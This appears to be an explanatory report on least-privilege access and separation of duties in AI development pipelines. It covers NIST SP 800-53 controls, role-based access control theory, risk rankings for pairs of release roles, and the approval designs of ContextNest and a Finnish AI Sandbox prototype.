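# Least-privilege access and role separation in AI development pipelines

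## Least privilege, separation of duties and the five roles

Least-privilege access and role separation are two ways for an organisation to limit what any one person or program can do to its computer systems. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Under separation of duties, the organisation splits a sensitive task so that no single person can complete it alone. Both ideas are older than modern AI, and companies that build AI models now apply them to training data, code, the live systems the public uses, and model weights. The weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

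### Where permissions can do damage

Developing and running an AI model involves data preparation, training, evaluation, storage of the weights, release and monitoring. Organisations divide this process differently. A draft outline on securing AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists only training, deployment and maintenance. The finer division helps because different permissions are dangerous at different steps.

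Engineers first collect, filter and label data such as text, images or business records. The main risk is write access to the finished training set, because someone who has it can plant examples that teach the model a hidden harmful behavior. Colleagues may well miss these examples, since nobody rereads a large dataset line by line. Read access is also a risk where the data contains customers' records.

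During training, a program works through the data and adjusts the model's weights. The program typically runs under its own account, which can read the whole dataset and write to the place where the weights are stored. An engineer may have neither permission, but if she can edit the training code, she can make the program use its permissions to do what she wants. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards, warns that when software runs at a higher privilege level than the people who start it, those people may indirectly get more privileges than they were assigned.

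In evaluation, staff test the trained model for ability and safety, and the results help decide whether it moves to the next stage. Dangerous permissions at this stage can look trivial, such as permission to change a pass mark or overwrite a score. Overwriting a score doesn't change the model, but it can mislead anyone who later relies on that score.

The finished weights are then stored as files. Read access alone is enough to do the worst damage at this step, because a thief who copies the files has the model. The owner still has the originals and may not notice the theft.

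Release means connecting the weights, filters and a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each user's message) to a product. Anyone who can edit those settings in the live system can change the product's behaviour for every user without retraining anything. Monitoring follows release, using logs to record who did what and alerts to flag unusual activity. Permission to delete log entries does little harm by itself, but it lets someone hide harm done at any earlier step.

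The steps also form a loop, which makes permissions harder to trace than an organisation chart suggests. One example in NIST's outline is a model that screens job applicants, which the employer updates after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. A recruiter who records the outcome of an interview is therefore writing training data for the next version, even if nobody gave her access to a training set.

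All of this damage amounts to theft, unauthorised change or false evidence. Theft is copying weights, data or prompts out of the organisation's control. Unauthorised change, which includes sabotage, is altering data, code, weights or live settings without the approval the organisation requires. False evidence is a test result, approval or log entry that wrongly indicates that a check took place or passed. Older security thinking tended to focus on one kind of harm at a time. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) contrasts military policy, which governs who can read what, with the needs of companies and civilian agencies, which often care more about who may perform which acts on which information. An AI developer needs to control both who can read its weights and who can change its training code and prompts.

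### Two principles that do different work

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the design principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The principle's coverage of programs matters for AI development, where automated jobs do much of the reading and writing. Ferraiolo and Kuhn later described how to apply the principle. An administrator identifies the user's job, works out the minimum privileges it requires, and restricts the user to those. This limits the privileges that the user, or a thief with her password, can misuse.

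Separation of duties came into computer security from the precautions businesses take against fraud. In a 1987 comparison of commercial and military security policies, David Clark and David Wilson made it one of the main ways to keep business data correct, by splitting an operation into parts that different people perform. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's wording, the rule is that for particular sets of transactions no single individual may execute all the transactions in the set. For example, one person initiates a payment and another authorises it. They add that some transactions, such as sending a suggestion to the administrator, don't need this treatment. An organisation therefore has to decide which of its tasks are sensitive before it can apply the principle.

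Separation of duties is a different requirement from least privilege, not a stricter form of it. Suppose a company gives an employee an account for checking new versions of a model. The account can run the safety tests on the candidate model, write the scores into the release record, and mark the model as passed. It cannot open the training data, copy the weights or access the live product. This account almost fully satisfies least privilege, because every permission serves the employee's job of evaluating models. Yet she can pass a failed model on her own, and so can anyone who steals her password. Removing permissions is not a solution, because she needs all of them to do the job as the company has defined it.

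The problem lies in that definition. Least privilege fits permissions to a job as already defined, while separation of duties governs how work is divided into jobs. The company in the example could let the employee keep running her tests and have someone else decide whether the model passes. It would also help to have the test program write the scores directly, so that nobody types them in.

A company could also make the opposite mistake by requiring two administrators to approve every release while letting both of them read every file in the weight store. Either administrator could then steal a model without the other's help.

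Even when duties are well separated, two people can still agree to cheat. NIST acknowledges this limit in its description, which says that separation reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Separation still helps because a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch a colleague's mistake.

### The five roles

For example, when a team wants to add a batch of customer-service transcripts to a model's training data, a requester asks for the change and an approver decides on it. An operator, who may be a person or a program, carries it out. A compliance officer checks that the process and its result meet internal policy and the law. A security analyst watches the access and activity logs and investigates anything odd. The table sets out a workable division of powers among the five roles.

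| Role | May | Must not | Needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Propose the change or ask for access, with a reason and an end date | Approve the request, or edit it after approval | The material the request concerns, and the decision with its reasons |
| Approver | Accept the request, refuse it or send it back | Decide on their own request, or carry out the action | The exact change, its purpose, the requester's identity and any test results |
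| Operator | Carry out the action as approved | Widen the action, or act without an approval | The approved version and the system it affects |
| Compliance officer | Check the process and the result, and report breaches | Make or approve the change under review | The request, the decision, the results and the rules that apply |
| Security analyst | Search logs, investigate and raise the alarm | Alter logs, or grant permissions | Activity across all the systems involved, tied to named people and programs |

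The approver's job is the easiest to reduce to a formality. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access to something. A prescript is meant to discourage abuse by giving someone the chance to judge whether the access is needed. An approver who sees only the title of a request cannot make that judgment. For the transcripts, she would have to know which customers they come from, whether anyone has removed names and account numbers, and which model will be trained on them.

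Approval also has to apply only to the exact version reviewed, and the operator needs to receive that version. If the requester swaps in a different batch of transcripts after the decision, the operator will load data that nobody reviewed, with a valid approval on file. The risk grows when the operator is an automated pipeline, because anyone who can edit the pipeline can change what it does.

The approver decides whether a change is a good idea. The compliance officer decides whether the team had a lawful basis for using customers' transcripts, whether the right person approved the request, and whether the resulting dataset matches the one described in the request. Banks also have a separate group test the model itself.

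The analyst needs log entries that identify who or what acted. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives authorisations a "principal" and treated it as the unit of accountability in a computer system, but noted that several individuals may use a single principal. When five engineers share one login, or a program runs under an engineer's own account, the analyst can see that the account downloaded the transcripts but not which person or program did it.

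These roles are functions rather than job titles. AWS's *MLOPS02-BP01 Establish ML roles and responsibilities*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests nine positions for a machine-learning team. Its model risk manager, who checks that models meet internal and external control requirements, does a compliance officer's work. Its "IT auditor" analyses system access, identifies anomalies and recommends remedies, which is closer to a security analyst's work. A data scientist or engineer on the list could be a requester one day and approve a colleague's request the next. AWS warns against over-privileged access and against relying on a single person for machine-learning tasks, though the second warning is mostly about a shortage of specialised expertise. An organisation could fill all nine positions and still let one engineer take a change from start to finish alone.

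Gaps in separation of duties often lie between systems. An engineer may be unable to approve her own change in the code repository but still hold the approver's role in the separate tool that puts code into production. Each tool looks correctly configured on its own. NIST tells organisations to consider all their systems when they set policy on separation, because violations can span several of them. The formal rules of role-based access control address which roles one person may safely combine and how software can block other combinations.

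### Why the auditor stands apart

An auditor later tests whether the controls worked. The auditor checks whether the requester described the transcripts accurately and whether the operator loaded only the approved batch. The audit also covers the people who did the checking. It examines whether the approver read the requests or accepted forty of them in ten minutes, whether the compliance officer followed up the breaches she found, and whether the analyst opened the alerts. An auditor who also held any of these five roles would be checking some of their own work.

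Independent auditors also need records that the people under audit do not control. NIST warns that someone with privileged access to a system, who is also the subject of an audit of it, may inhibit the audit or modify its records. It therefore calls for audit privileges to be separate from other privileges, and for security staff who administer access control not to administer audit functions. Otherwise an administrator could give herself access to the weights, copy them, remove the access and delete the log entries for all three actions.

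The auditor needs only read access, but the records must be detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. FedRAMP, the US government's cloud-security programme, publishes an edition of NIST's logging controls called *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. It requires each record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. For the transcripts, that would let an auditor match the person who asked against the person who approved, and both against the account that loaded the data.

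### What NIST SP 800-53 asks

NIST puts these ideas into three numbered controls in SP 800-53. NIST (2025) issued the current edition, Release 5.2.0, on 27 August 2025, mainly to improve the security of software updates and patches. *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (NIST, 2016), a page NIST still updates, lists no changes to the three controls.

- AC-5, separation of duties: organisations identify and document the duties of individuals that need separating, and define access authorisations to support the separation.
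- AC-6, least privilege: organisations allow users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the authorised access they need for their assigned tasks.
- AU-9, protection of audit information: organisations protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and alert designated people when they detect any of these.

NIST does not specify in AC-5 which duties an organisation must separate, and neither does FedRAMP's *Access Control*. A developer could therefore document a separation between payroll and purchasing as evidence for AC-5 while leaving model releases to one engineer. AC-6 has more detailed additions, including periodic reviews to remove privileges that people no longer need and logging of each use of a privileged function.

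Protection for audit records (AU-9) is the most widely required of the three controls. FedRAMP includes it in its Class B, C and D baselines (sets of controls for different classes of system), but includes AC-5 and AC-6 only in C and D. Only Class D includes the stronger version of AU-9 that requires records to be stored on a physically separate system, and no baseline includes the versions that require write-once media or two people to authorise deletion. An organisation can therefore meet the standard baselines with logs that a single administrator can erase.

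These controls cover computer systems in general. NIST is adapting them to AI through "overlays", which are selections of controls tailored to one kind of system. Its January 2026 outline extends AC-6 to the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", so a model can hold permissions as well as be protected by them. The outline covers predictive AI and proposes no AI-specific version of AC-5 or AU-9. NIST assumes that the organisation already has NIST's moderate baseline in place, which contains both. NIST also plans an overlay for AI developers as part of *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project took that name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. Until NIST publishes the developer overlay, developers have to work out for themselves which duties in a model pipeline to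 separate.

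## How role-based access control separates duties in a model release

Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as release approver, and then gives people that role. Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed it as an alternative to discretionary access control, under which anyone who controls a file can let other people read or change it. They argued that discretionary control doesn't suit many companies, because the company owns the data and its employees only work with it. In their hospital example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but can't pass that permission on to a nurse. An AI company would want the same restriction for model weights, so that an engineer who is allowed to read them can't share the folder with a colleague.

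### Users, roles and permissions

Ferraiolo and Kuhn built roles out of transactions, each of which is a program together with the data it acts on, such as recording a deposit in the savings file. Read and write access alone is often too coarse to separate duties. A bank teller who records deposits and an accounting supervisor who corrects them may need the same access to the same files and differ only in which program each may run. A model's release record has the same problem, because the engineer who adds test results and the manager who marks the release as approved both write to it. A company that controls only write access therefore cannot separate their duties.

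Three rules then determine what someone can do at a given moment:

1. She can run a transaction only if she has an active role.
2. Her active role must be one that she has authorisation to use.
3. The transaction must be one that the role allows.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a system can still refuse a transaction that the role allows. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee supervisor who gets only some of a supervisor's transactions.

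Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, gave the model a common vocabulary. By NIST's account, the American National Standards Institute adopted the proposal as an industry standard in 2004. Its main parts are:

- **User:** a person. The definition could extend to machines and autonomous agents, but Ferraiolo and colleagues leave these out for simplicity.
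- **Permission:** approval to perform an operation on an object, such as copying the weights of a particular model.
- **User assignment:** the list of which users hold which roles.
- **Permission assignment:** the list of which permissions belong to which roles.
- **Session:** a period of work in which one user switches on some or all of her roles.
- **Role hierarchy:** a ranking in which a senior role includes all the permissions of the roles below it, and everyone in the senior role counts as a member of the junior ones.

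An administrator can work out what an engineer is allowed to do by looking up her roles in the user assignment, then the permissions of those roles in the permission assignment. If she moves from the release team to research, the administrator replaces one entry with another instead of tracking down every permission she has accumulated. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) point out in *Role-Based Access Control Models* that a role joins a set of people to a set of permissions, whereas a user group is typically just a set of people.

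Sessions help with least privilege. An engineer who holds both the requester and operator roles can switch on only the requester role while she writes a proposal, so a mistake or a malicious program in that session cannot change the live product. Hierarchies save administrators from assigning the same permissions to each role separately. In the 1992 hospital example, the Doctor role includes everything in Intern, which includes everything in Healer. An AI company could put a basic employee role, with access to internal documentation, underneath all its release roles.

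### Static and dynamic separation

Ferraiolo and Kuhn used their payment example to distinguish two forms of separation. Under static separation, no one who can initiate payments can ever authorise one. Dynamic separation lets an employee hold both roles, but she cannot authorise a payment she initiated. Static separation needs only a list of who holds which role. For dynamic separation, the system must also record who initiated each payment and check that someone else is authorising it.

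Suppose an AI company has twelve engineers who work on releases. With static separation, it might make four of them approvers, who could then never propose a release. With dynamic separation, all twelve could propose and approve releases, but the release tool would reject an engineer's approval of her own proposal. Ferraiolo and Kuhn warned that a static policy can be so rigid in commercial use that the security costs more than the losses it prevents.

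Dynamic separation works only if the record correctly shows who proposed each change. If an engineer writes a change and persuades a colleague to submit it under his own name, she can approve her own work, and the record will show two different people as proposer and approver. Static separation guards against this only if it also stops approvers from editing the code.

Static separation can fail when people change jobs. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe an employee, Bob, who places an order for goods. His employer then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An engineer who moves from the team that proposes releases to the team that approves them could likewise approve any of their own proposals that are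 still open. Li and colleagues suggest clearing open tasks before removing a permission, or keeping a record of who did what on each task.

"Dynamic separation" has another meaning in the 2001 proposal, where a user cannot activate conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't separate duties, because an engineer can log in as requester, propose a release, log out, then log in again as approver and approve it. They consider the rule a form of least privilege. Buyers of a product advertised as having dynamic separation therefore need to know whether it checks each session or each release, since only a check on each release stops people from approving their own work.

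### How many people a task needs

A release can involve more than two jobs, and a company may want to guarantee that it takes, say, three people without prescribing who does each job. Li and colleagues distinguish this goal from the mechanism meant to achieve it.

The goal is a separation-of-duty policy, written ssod({p₁, …, pₙ}, k), where p₁ to pₙ are the permissions that the task needs and k is a number from 2 to n. The policy holds if no group of fewer than k users has all n permissions between them.

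Role-based access control separates duties with a mutually-exclusive-roles constraint, written smer({r₁, …, rₘ}, t), where t is a number from 2 to m. The constraint holds if no user has t or more of the m roles.

A purchase, for example, might have four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. The company's policy requires at least three people overall, and at least two for ordering and payment. Alice's roles let her check deliveries and authorise payments, and Bob's let him order goods and match invoices. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they have all four permissions, which breaks the three-person policy.

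A program can check the constraint quickly by counting how many of the listed roles each user has and comparing that number with t. The work grows in proportion to the number of users, roles and constraints. When an administrator gives someone a new role, the program only has to recheck that person.

The policy is harder to check because a program must show that no group of k − 1 people has the full set of permissions. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. A direct search there would check 40,000 individuals for a two-person policy, about 800 million pairs for a three-person policy, and more than ten trillion groups of three for a four-person policy.

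Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, a class that computer scientists treat as intractable. Given a group that breaks the policy, a program can quickly confirm the violation by combining the members' permissions. Showing that no such group exists is harder. The proof uses set covering, the problem of deciding whether a limited number of sets can together contain every item on a list. In a release, each person's permissions form a set, and the list contains every permission the release needs. The straightforward method takes time that grows exponentially only in k, the number of people the policy requires, so checking a two- or three-person policy for a team of a few hundred is easy.

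Constraints leave the problem in place because someone still has to verify that they achieve the policy. Li and colleagues show that this verification is also coNP-complete, even with simple pairs of exclusive roles and a two-person policy. This is not a reason to avoid constraints, and Li and colleagues don't treat it as one.

A company has to repeat the verification only when it changes the role hierarchy or a role's permissions, which happens less often than people joining, leaving or changing jobs. It can also express the verification as a satisfiability problem (whether some combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions), and existing programs solve most of these problems efficiently.

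### Five roles, five permissions

Anyone can verify a small release process by hand. Suppose a release requires permissions to propose it, approve it, deploy it, certify that it meets the rules, and confirm that logging and alerts are working, and each of these five permissions belongs to exactly one role.

If nobody may hold t of the m roles, each person holds at most t − 1. The release therefore needs at least m/(t − 1) people, rounded up. With five roles, the numbers are:

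| t | Most roles one person may hold | Fewest people who can complete a release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Setting t at either 4 or 5 requires at least two people. If the company only wants two people, t = 5 fits better because it allows every arrangement that a two-person policy would allow. But the company could then meet its policy with very little protection, because one person could propose, approve, deploy and certify a release as long as a colleague confirms that the logs are working.

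For a three-person policy, no set of these constraints fits exactly. Setting t = 3 guarantees at least three people, but it also forbids some arrangements that already need three, such as one person with three roles and two colleagues with one each. Alternatively, the company could pick any three of the five roles and forbid anyone to hold two of them. There are ten such trios, so Li and colleagues' method produces eleven possible constraints and leaves the choice to the administrator.

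If a company makes the requester, approver and operator roles mutually exclusive, three different people must propose, approve and deploy each change. If it instead makes the requester, compliance officer and security analyst roles mutually exclusive, a release still needs three people, but one engineer can propose, approve and deploy it.

### How overlapping roles break the count

The formula works only if each permission belongs to one role and no role contains another. Suppose the company starts with t = 2, so a release needs five people. It then creates an incident lead role, which can approve and deploy a release when the product malfunctions at night, but doesn't add the role to the constraint. An engineer who is both requester and incident lead can now propose, approve and deploy a release, with only the compliance officer and the analyst needed to complete it. The minimum has fallen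 from five people to three, though every check of the constraint still passes. Adding the incident lead to the constraint raises the minimum only to four, because that role covers two of the five permissions.

Kuhn describes an abstract version of this problem in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*. Roles A and B are mutually exclusive, but roles C and D together hold the same permissions as B. A user who takes A, C and D therefore has the permissions of both exclusive roles. Kuhn's remedy is complete exclusion, under which no permission in an exclusive role may belong to any other role. He proves that, combined with static separation, this stops any one person from completing the task alone.

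Inheritance can also hide a conflict. If the company creates a release manager role senior to both requester and approver, a new release manager inherits both sets of permissions. A program that counts only direct assignments would count one role and find no conflict. Ferraiolo and colleagues therefore count inherited roles as well, which means nobody can become release manager without breaking the constraint.

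Kuhn proves that two mutually exclusive roles cannot share a senior role, so a system with even one exclusive pair cannot have a "root" role that includes all the others. Unix-like operating systems come with a root account that has this unlimited power. A company that keeps one on its release servers has to restrict it tightly or accept that its separation of duties doesn't constrain anyone who can log in as root. Exclusive roles can safely share a junior role, such as the basic employee role.

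Sometimes a single permission covers two jobs. *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello, 2008) gives the example of an application with only one function for both creating and approving invoices. A release tool with a single "publish" button would have the same problem, and no rule about roles could fix it, so the company would have to change the tool.

Colantonio and colleagues propose defining conflicts by business activity. Business staff decide which activities conflict, such as proposing and approving a release, and IT staff list the permissions that each activity uses. Software can then identify which roles conflict. The researchers argue that this is more manageable because a large company may have hundreds of thousands of permissions but only a few hundred activities. It would also flag the incident lead role, which combines approval and deployment,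 as soon as the company declared those two activities to be in conflict.

### The ten pairs of roles

Some combinations of roles are more dangerous than others, and counting the people involved doesn't show which. The table ranks the ten possible pairs of the five roles by whether one person holding both could put an unreviewed change into the live product and whether that person could also hide it. The rankings are judgements and depend on the tools a company uses. A "fingerprint" in the table is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change.

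| Roles held by one person | What that person could do | How someone might notice | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester and approver | Accept her own proposal, however risky | The same name appears as requester and approver | Highest |
| Approver and operator | Approve and deploy a version nobody proposed | The release has no matching request | Highest |
| Operator and security analyst | Deploy an unapproved version and close the alert | An auditor compares live versions with approvals | Highest |
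| Requester and operator | Get one version approved and deploy another | The live version's fingerprint differs from the approved one | High |
| Operator and compliance officer | Deploy the wrong version and certify it as correct | An automatic fingerprint check contradicts the certificate | High |
| Approver and compliance officer | Accept an improper request and certify the decision | An auditor rereads a sample of approvals | Medium |
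| Requester and compliance officer | Misdescribe a change and clear it as lawful | The approver compares the description with the actual change | Medium |
| Requester and security analyst | Obtain access, misuse it and dismiss the alerts | A second analyst reopens a sample of closed alerts | Medium |
| Approver and security analyst | Grant suspicious access and ignore what follows | The same name appears on the approval and the closed alert | Medium |
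| Compliance officer and security analyst | Overlook a breach in both the paperwork and the logs | An auditor finds it later | Lower |

The requester and approver roles are the obvious pair to separate, because someone who holds both can approve their own request, and the operator, seeing a valid approval, has no reason to stop. If someone is both approver and operator, the only evidence of an unauthorized release is the missing request, and they may be able to forge one if the tool doesn't check who sent it. The operator and analyst pair is easier to miss because neither role approves anything. This pair belongs one risk level lower if the release tool blocks deployment without a recorded approval.

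The compliance officer and analyst pair comes last because neither role can change the model. Giving both roles to one person is still risky, since a breach could go unnoticed until the next audit if that person is careless.

A small team can avoid all three of the highest-priority role pairs by assigning the requester, approver and operator roles to different people and not letting the operator also be the security analyst. Three people are enough if one is requester and analyst, another is approver and compliance officer, and the third is operator. Two medium-priority pairs remain, which the auditor would need to watch.

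### Collusion and the role administrator

Requiring more people for a release doesn't remove the risk of collusion. To make it less likely, Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend giving the tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests. An approver whose bonus depends on the same launch date as the requester's is a poor choice, even if the two never conspire.

The count of people can also be wrong without collusion. In the formal model, each user is a person, but software usually counts accounts, so an engineer who controls both a requester account and an approver account is counted as two people.

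A more basic problem is that somebody has to maintain the list of who holds which role. An administrator who can edit it freely can make herself an approver, approve a change and then remove the role. An account that can both approve changes and edit the rule requiring approval poses the same problem. Sandhu and Bhamidipati's *Role-Based Administration of User-Role Assignment* applies RBAC to this problem, using administrative roles that govern who may assign users to which roles. A research lead could then appoint requesters for her own team but not approvers.

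Jayaraman, Ganesh and colleagues (2018) give a detailed example of such rules in *ARBAC Policy for a Large Multi-National Bank*. They extended an earlier study of a European bank branch to 18 branches with 33 roles each, or 594 in all. Each business division in a branch has five non-managerial roles, and nobody may hold more than three of them (the t = 4 case above), so any task that needs all five takes at least two people.

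Jayaraman and colleagues describe a bank where no one may hold more than three of the five non-managerial roles in the financial analysis division. They enforce this limit with conditions on each assignment. For example, an administrator can make someone a clerk only if that person has no more than two of the other four roles. The clerk role alone needs eleven rules: one for a person with none of the other roles, four for a person with one, and six for a person with two. They also show how to ask whether any series of permitted assignments could give someone four of the five roles, and suggest that model-checking software could answer this before the bank puts the policy into use.

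Their case study shows that a company can write such limits down precisely, but it doesn't test them in a working bank. The design also gives a lot of power to a single Admin role, which handles every assignment and removal and can remove any role. If an AI company copied it, an administrator could take away an engineer's requester role and then make her an approver without breaking a condition, the same trick Bob used. The company would also need someone to appoint the administrators.

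The usual safeguard is to manage administrative roles separately and keep their holders out of the release process. A company can also require a second person to confirm each change to the role list, and have someone outside the administrators' team review those changes later. The reviewer should check each approval against the roles the approver held both when the request was made and when she approved it, because a list of current roles won't show a temporary appointment that has since ended.

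### When there aren't enough people

Strict separation of duties can stop work altogether. In *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016) describe a tension between protecting resources and letting people do their jobs. They discuss earlier work on resilience, an organisation's ability to meet its rules when some of its people are absent.

The five-role release is a good illustration. With t = 2 and exactly five people, one person's holiday halts every release. To have a backup for each role, the company needs ten people, since nobody may hold more than one. With t = 3, it needs only five. They could hold these pairs of roles:

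- approver and compliance officer
- compliance officer and operator
- operator and requester
- requester and security analyst
- security analyst and approver

Two people hold each role, so any four of these people can still complete a release. Nobody holds both roles in any of the three highest-priority pairs. With only four people present, though, someone has to perform two roles on the same release. The company should decide in advance which pairs of roles it would let one person perform.

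Dynamic separation helps small teams most, because each person can hold several roles and the tool only has to stop people combining them on the same item. For organisations that cannot divide permissions rigidly, Kuhn suggests a weaker arrangement that applies exclusion within each session and uses later audits to check whether anyone broke the separation. Audits work better when the harm can be reversed. A reviewer who finds an improper change to a system prompt the next day can undo it, but if an engineer has copied the model weights, the review may identify her without recovering the copy.

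### ContextNest's rule for authors and approvers

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that applies dynamic separation to documents. The system, also called ContextNest, is a specification with open-source software for collections of documents that AI agents consult while they work. The documents can include company policies, prompt templates and definitions of how an agent should behave, so someone who edits one may change what an agent does without changing the model. Each document is either a draft or published, and agents normally receive only published ones.

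People who look after documents in ContextNest have one of three roles. Viewers can read, editors can also make changes, and reviewers can also approve or reject. Because reviewers can both edit and approve, the roles alone don't separate those duties. ContextNest's governed mode therefore requires someone other than a version's author to change it from draft to published. Two reviewers can approve each other's documents but not their own, which is the same rule Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe for payments.

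The software applies the rule at its API, the interface through which other programs request changes to a document's status. If the software only hid the approve button from authors, an author could still send the approval request with a short script.

The protection has several gaps. Governed mode is off by default, and without it new documents become available to agents immediately. One line in the configuration turns it on, so a company needs to control who can edit that line. Other software can follow the specification without enforcing the reviewer rule. Someone with write access to the stored files could also bypass the API. ContextNest links the fingerprints of successive versions so that later tampering should be detectable, but Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that a person with write access can alter both the documents and the fingerprints.

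The ContextNest paper reports experiments on how reliably agents retrieve the right documents and how much text this takes, but no test of the approval rule. The rule depends on accurate authorship records, and ContextNest records only one author for each version, so a reviewer who wrote half of a document under a colleague's name could still approve it.

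## A shared AI research platform with graded approvals

ContextNest's rule governs one kind of action, publishing a document. The AI Sandbox, a Finnish prototype on which universities and companies would share data, models and computing power, has to govern many kinds of action by people who may work for different employers. Waseem, Islam and colleagues describe it in two 2026 papers. *AI Sandbox* sets out its architecture and proposed policies, and *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* reports how they built and tested the software.

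### Who built it and who uses it

GPT Lab, a research group at Tampere University, designed and programmed the platform. DIMECC, which coordinated the project, reviewed the prototype every two weeks. Bittium, Solita and the small software firm Q4US told the researchers what they needed. Bittium, which makes secure communications systems, stressed keeping each organisation's data separate. Solita, which works on data and cloud services, wanted anonymisation and compliance with national data laws.

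These companies gave interviews and feedback, but that does not show that they ran their research on the platform. The prototype is online, hosted by CSC, Finland's computing centre for research, but there is little public evidence of use. GPT-Lab's *Academic Hub* invites visitors to join "thousands of researchers", above a notice that all data and interactions are for demonstration only. Its counters for active researchers and projects read zero, although these could be default values. GPT-Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* has a notice that the answers describe how the system "will operate". The clearest sign of activity is a page in GPT-Lab's *Collaboration Space* where members of a pilot called Maisa can share files and updates.

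### The responsibility matrix

Waseem and colleagues divide the work with a responsibility matrix, often called a RACI matrix after the initials of its four roles. Those responsible (R) do the work, and whoever is accountable (A) answers for the result. Those consulted (C) give their views, and those informed (I) hear about the work.

The platform operator in the matrix would be a neutral body, such as a foundation or a university service, that runs the platform day to day. Each university or company has an organisation administrator. A principal investigator (PI) leads a research project, and a steering group represents academia, business and the public sector.

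| Activity | Platform operator | Organisation administrator | Research administrator or PI | Security and compliance | Steering group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving new users | A/R | R | C | C | I |
| Approving datasets | C | A/R | R | C | I |
| Raising computing quotas | C | A/R | R | C | I |
| Signing off a project's release | C | A/R | R | C | I |
| Major policy changes | C | I | I | C | A |
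| Security incidents | C | C | I | A/R | I |
| Compliance audit and evidence | C | R | R | A | I |

A matrix like this is useful for finding unassigned work, such as major policy changes, which have someone accountable but nobody responsible for doing them. It is less useful for setting permissions, because none of the letters means "requests", "approves" or "may refuse". Two people marked R for the same dataset could be the person who requests it and the person who accepts it, and a programmer with only the matrix could not tell which was which. Waseem and colleagues make some of these distinctions in their written policies.

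### Joining the platform

A new user requests an account by registering, confirming an email address, choosing a role and naming an organisation. The software may automatically approve accounts for low-risk roles, such as student or viewer. Requests for sensitive roles, such as corporate administrator or government official, go to an organisation administrator. A research administrator may co-approve people joining her own project, and security and compliance staff can advise. The platform then changes the account's status from pending to approved or rejected, and the audit log records the administrator's action.

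Applicants choose their own role, which determines how closely they are vetted. Confirming an email address shows that an applicant can read the mailbox, but doesn't prove that she is a student. The safety of automatic approval therefore depends on what the student role permits. If students can open every shared project at their university, other people have a reason to pose as students.

An organisation administrator has to review each new corporate administrator, but a company that has just joined doesn't have an organisation administrator yet. GPT-Lab's *Company Hub* tells companies to complete a profile and "get verified", but doesn't specify who verifies them. The platform operator is the natural choice, since it is accountable for new users.

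### Adding a dataset

Suppose a principal investigator at a university wants to add patient records that she has a permit to use. She must register the dataset's source, permit, legal basis, storage location and deletion date, and justify its scientific use. Her organisation administrator consults the platform operator and the security and compliance staff, then decides whether to accept the dataset. A project that uses health data also needs a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people in the records, before it can start.

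The records would then go into an isolated workspace. Waseem and colleagues don't assign a separate person to load them, and the administrator's A/R suggests she could both approve the dataset and load it. The log should show who used the data, what they did, when and why, and a separate record should trace the data through training to the finished model. Access would expire after a set time, with a review every quarter.

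The current prototype is a poor place to try this. CSC's *Rahti detailed service description* lists no certifications for the cloud service that hosts it, and leaves users to judge whether the service suits sensitive categories of personal data. *Processing of Sensitive Data*, from Kielipankki (the Language Bank of Finland), states that its systems are not designed for such data, apart from CSC's dedicated Sensitive Data services. However, GPT Lab built a working service that anonymises data before the platform passes it to outside AI providers.

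The matrix covers data coming in but has no row for data going out, which is where theft happens. The written policy requires a review before sensitive data leaves but doesn't say who does it. The rule is clearer on UTHPC's *Sensitive data analysis platform*, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, where machines have no connection to the outside world and files can leave only with approval from the data owner's side. An administrator who wants her project to succeed therefore can't release someone else's records on her own.

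### Getting more computing time

A researcher who needs more graphics processors (GPUs) fills in a form with the hardware, the dates and a reason, and the platform calculates the cost. The request has to belong to an approved project. The organisation administrator asks the platform operator whether there is capacity, asks the security and compliance staff whether the work will stay isolated from other users, and then decides. If the administrator approves the request, the platform would allocate the processors and log the approval, the usage and the cost to the project.

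The prototype handles approvals but does not allocate real processors. Waseem and colleagues explain that its processors are entries in a database and that no program connects an approved request to a real machine. The prototype can therefore demonstrate that a request reaches the right administrator, but not that a researcher with a ten-hour quota is cut off after ten hours.

### Deciding which requests need a person

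Automatic approval is meant to save reviewers' attention. An administrator who has to click through two hundred student accounts is likely to check a corporate administrator's account just as quickly. Waseem and colleagues sort new users by role, but they don't say who decides that a role is low-risk or describe the rule in enough detail for anyone to test it.

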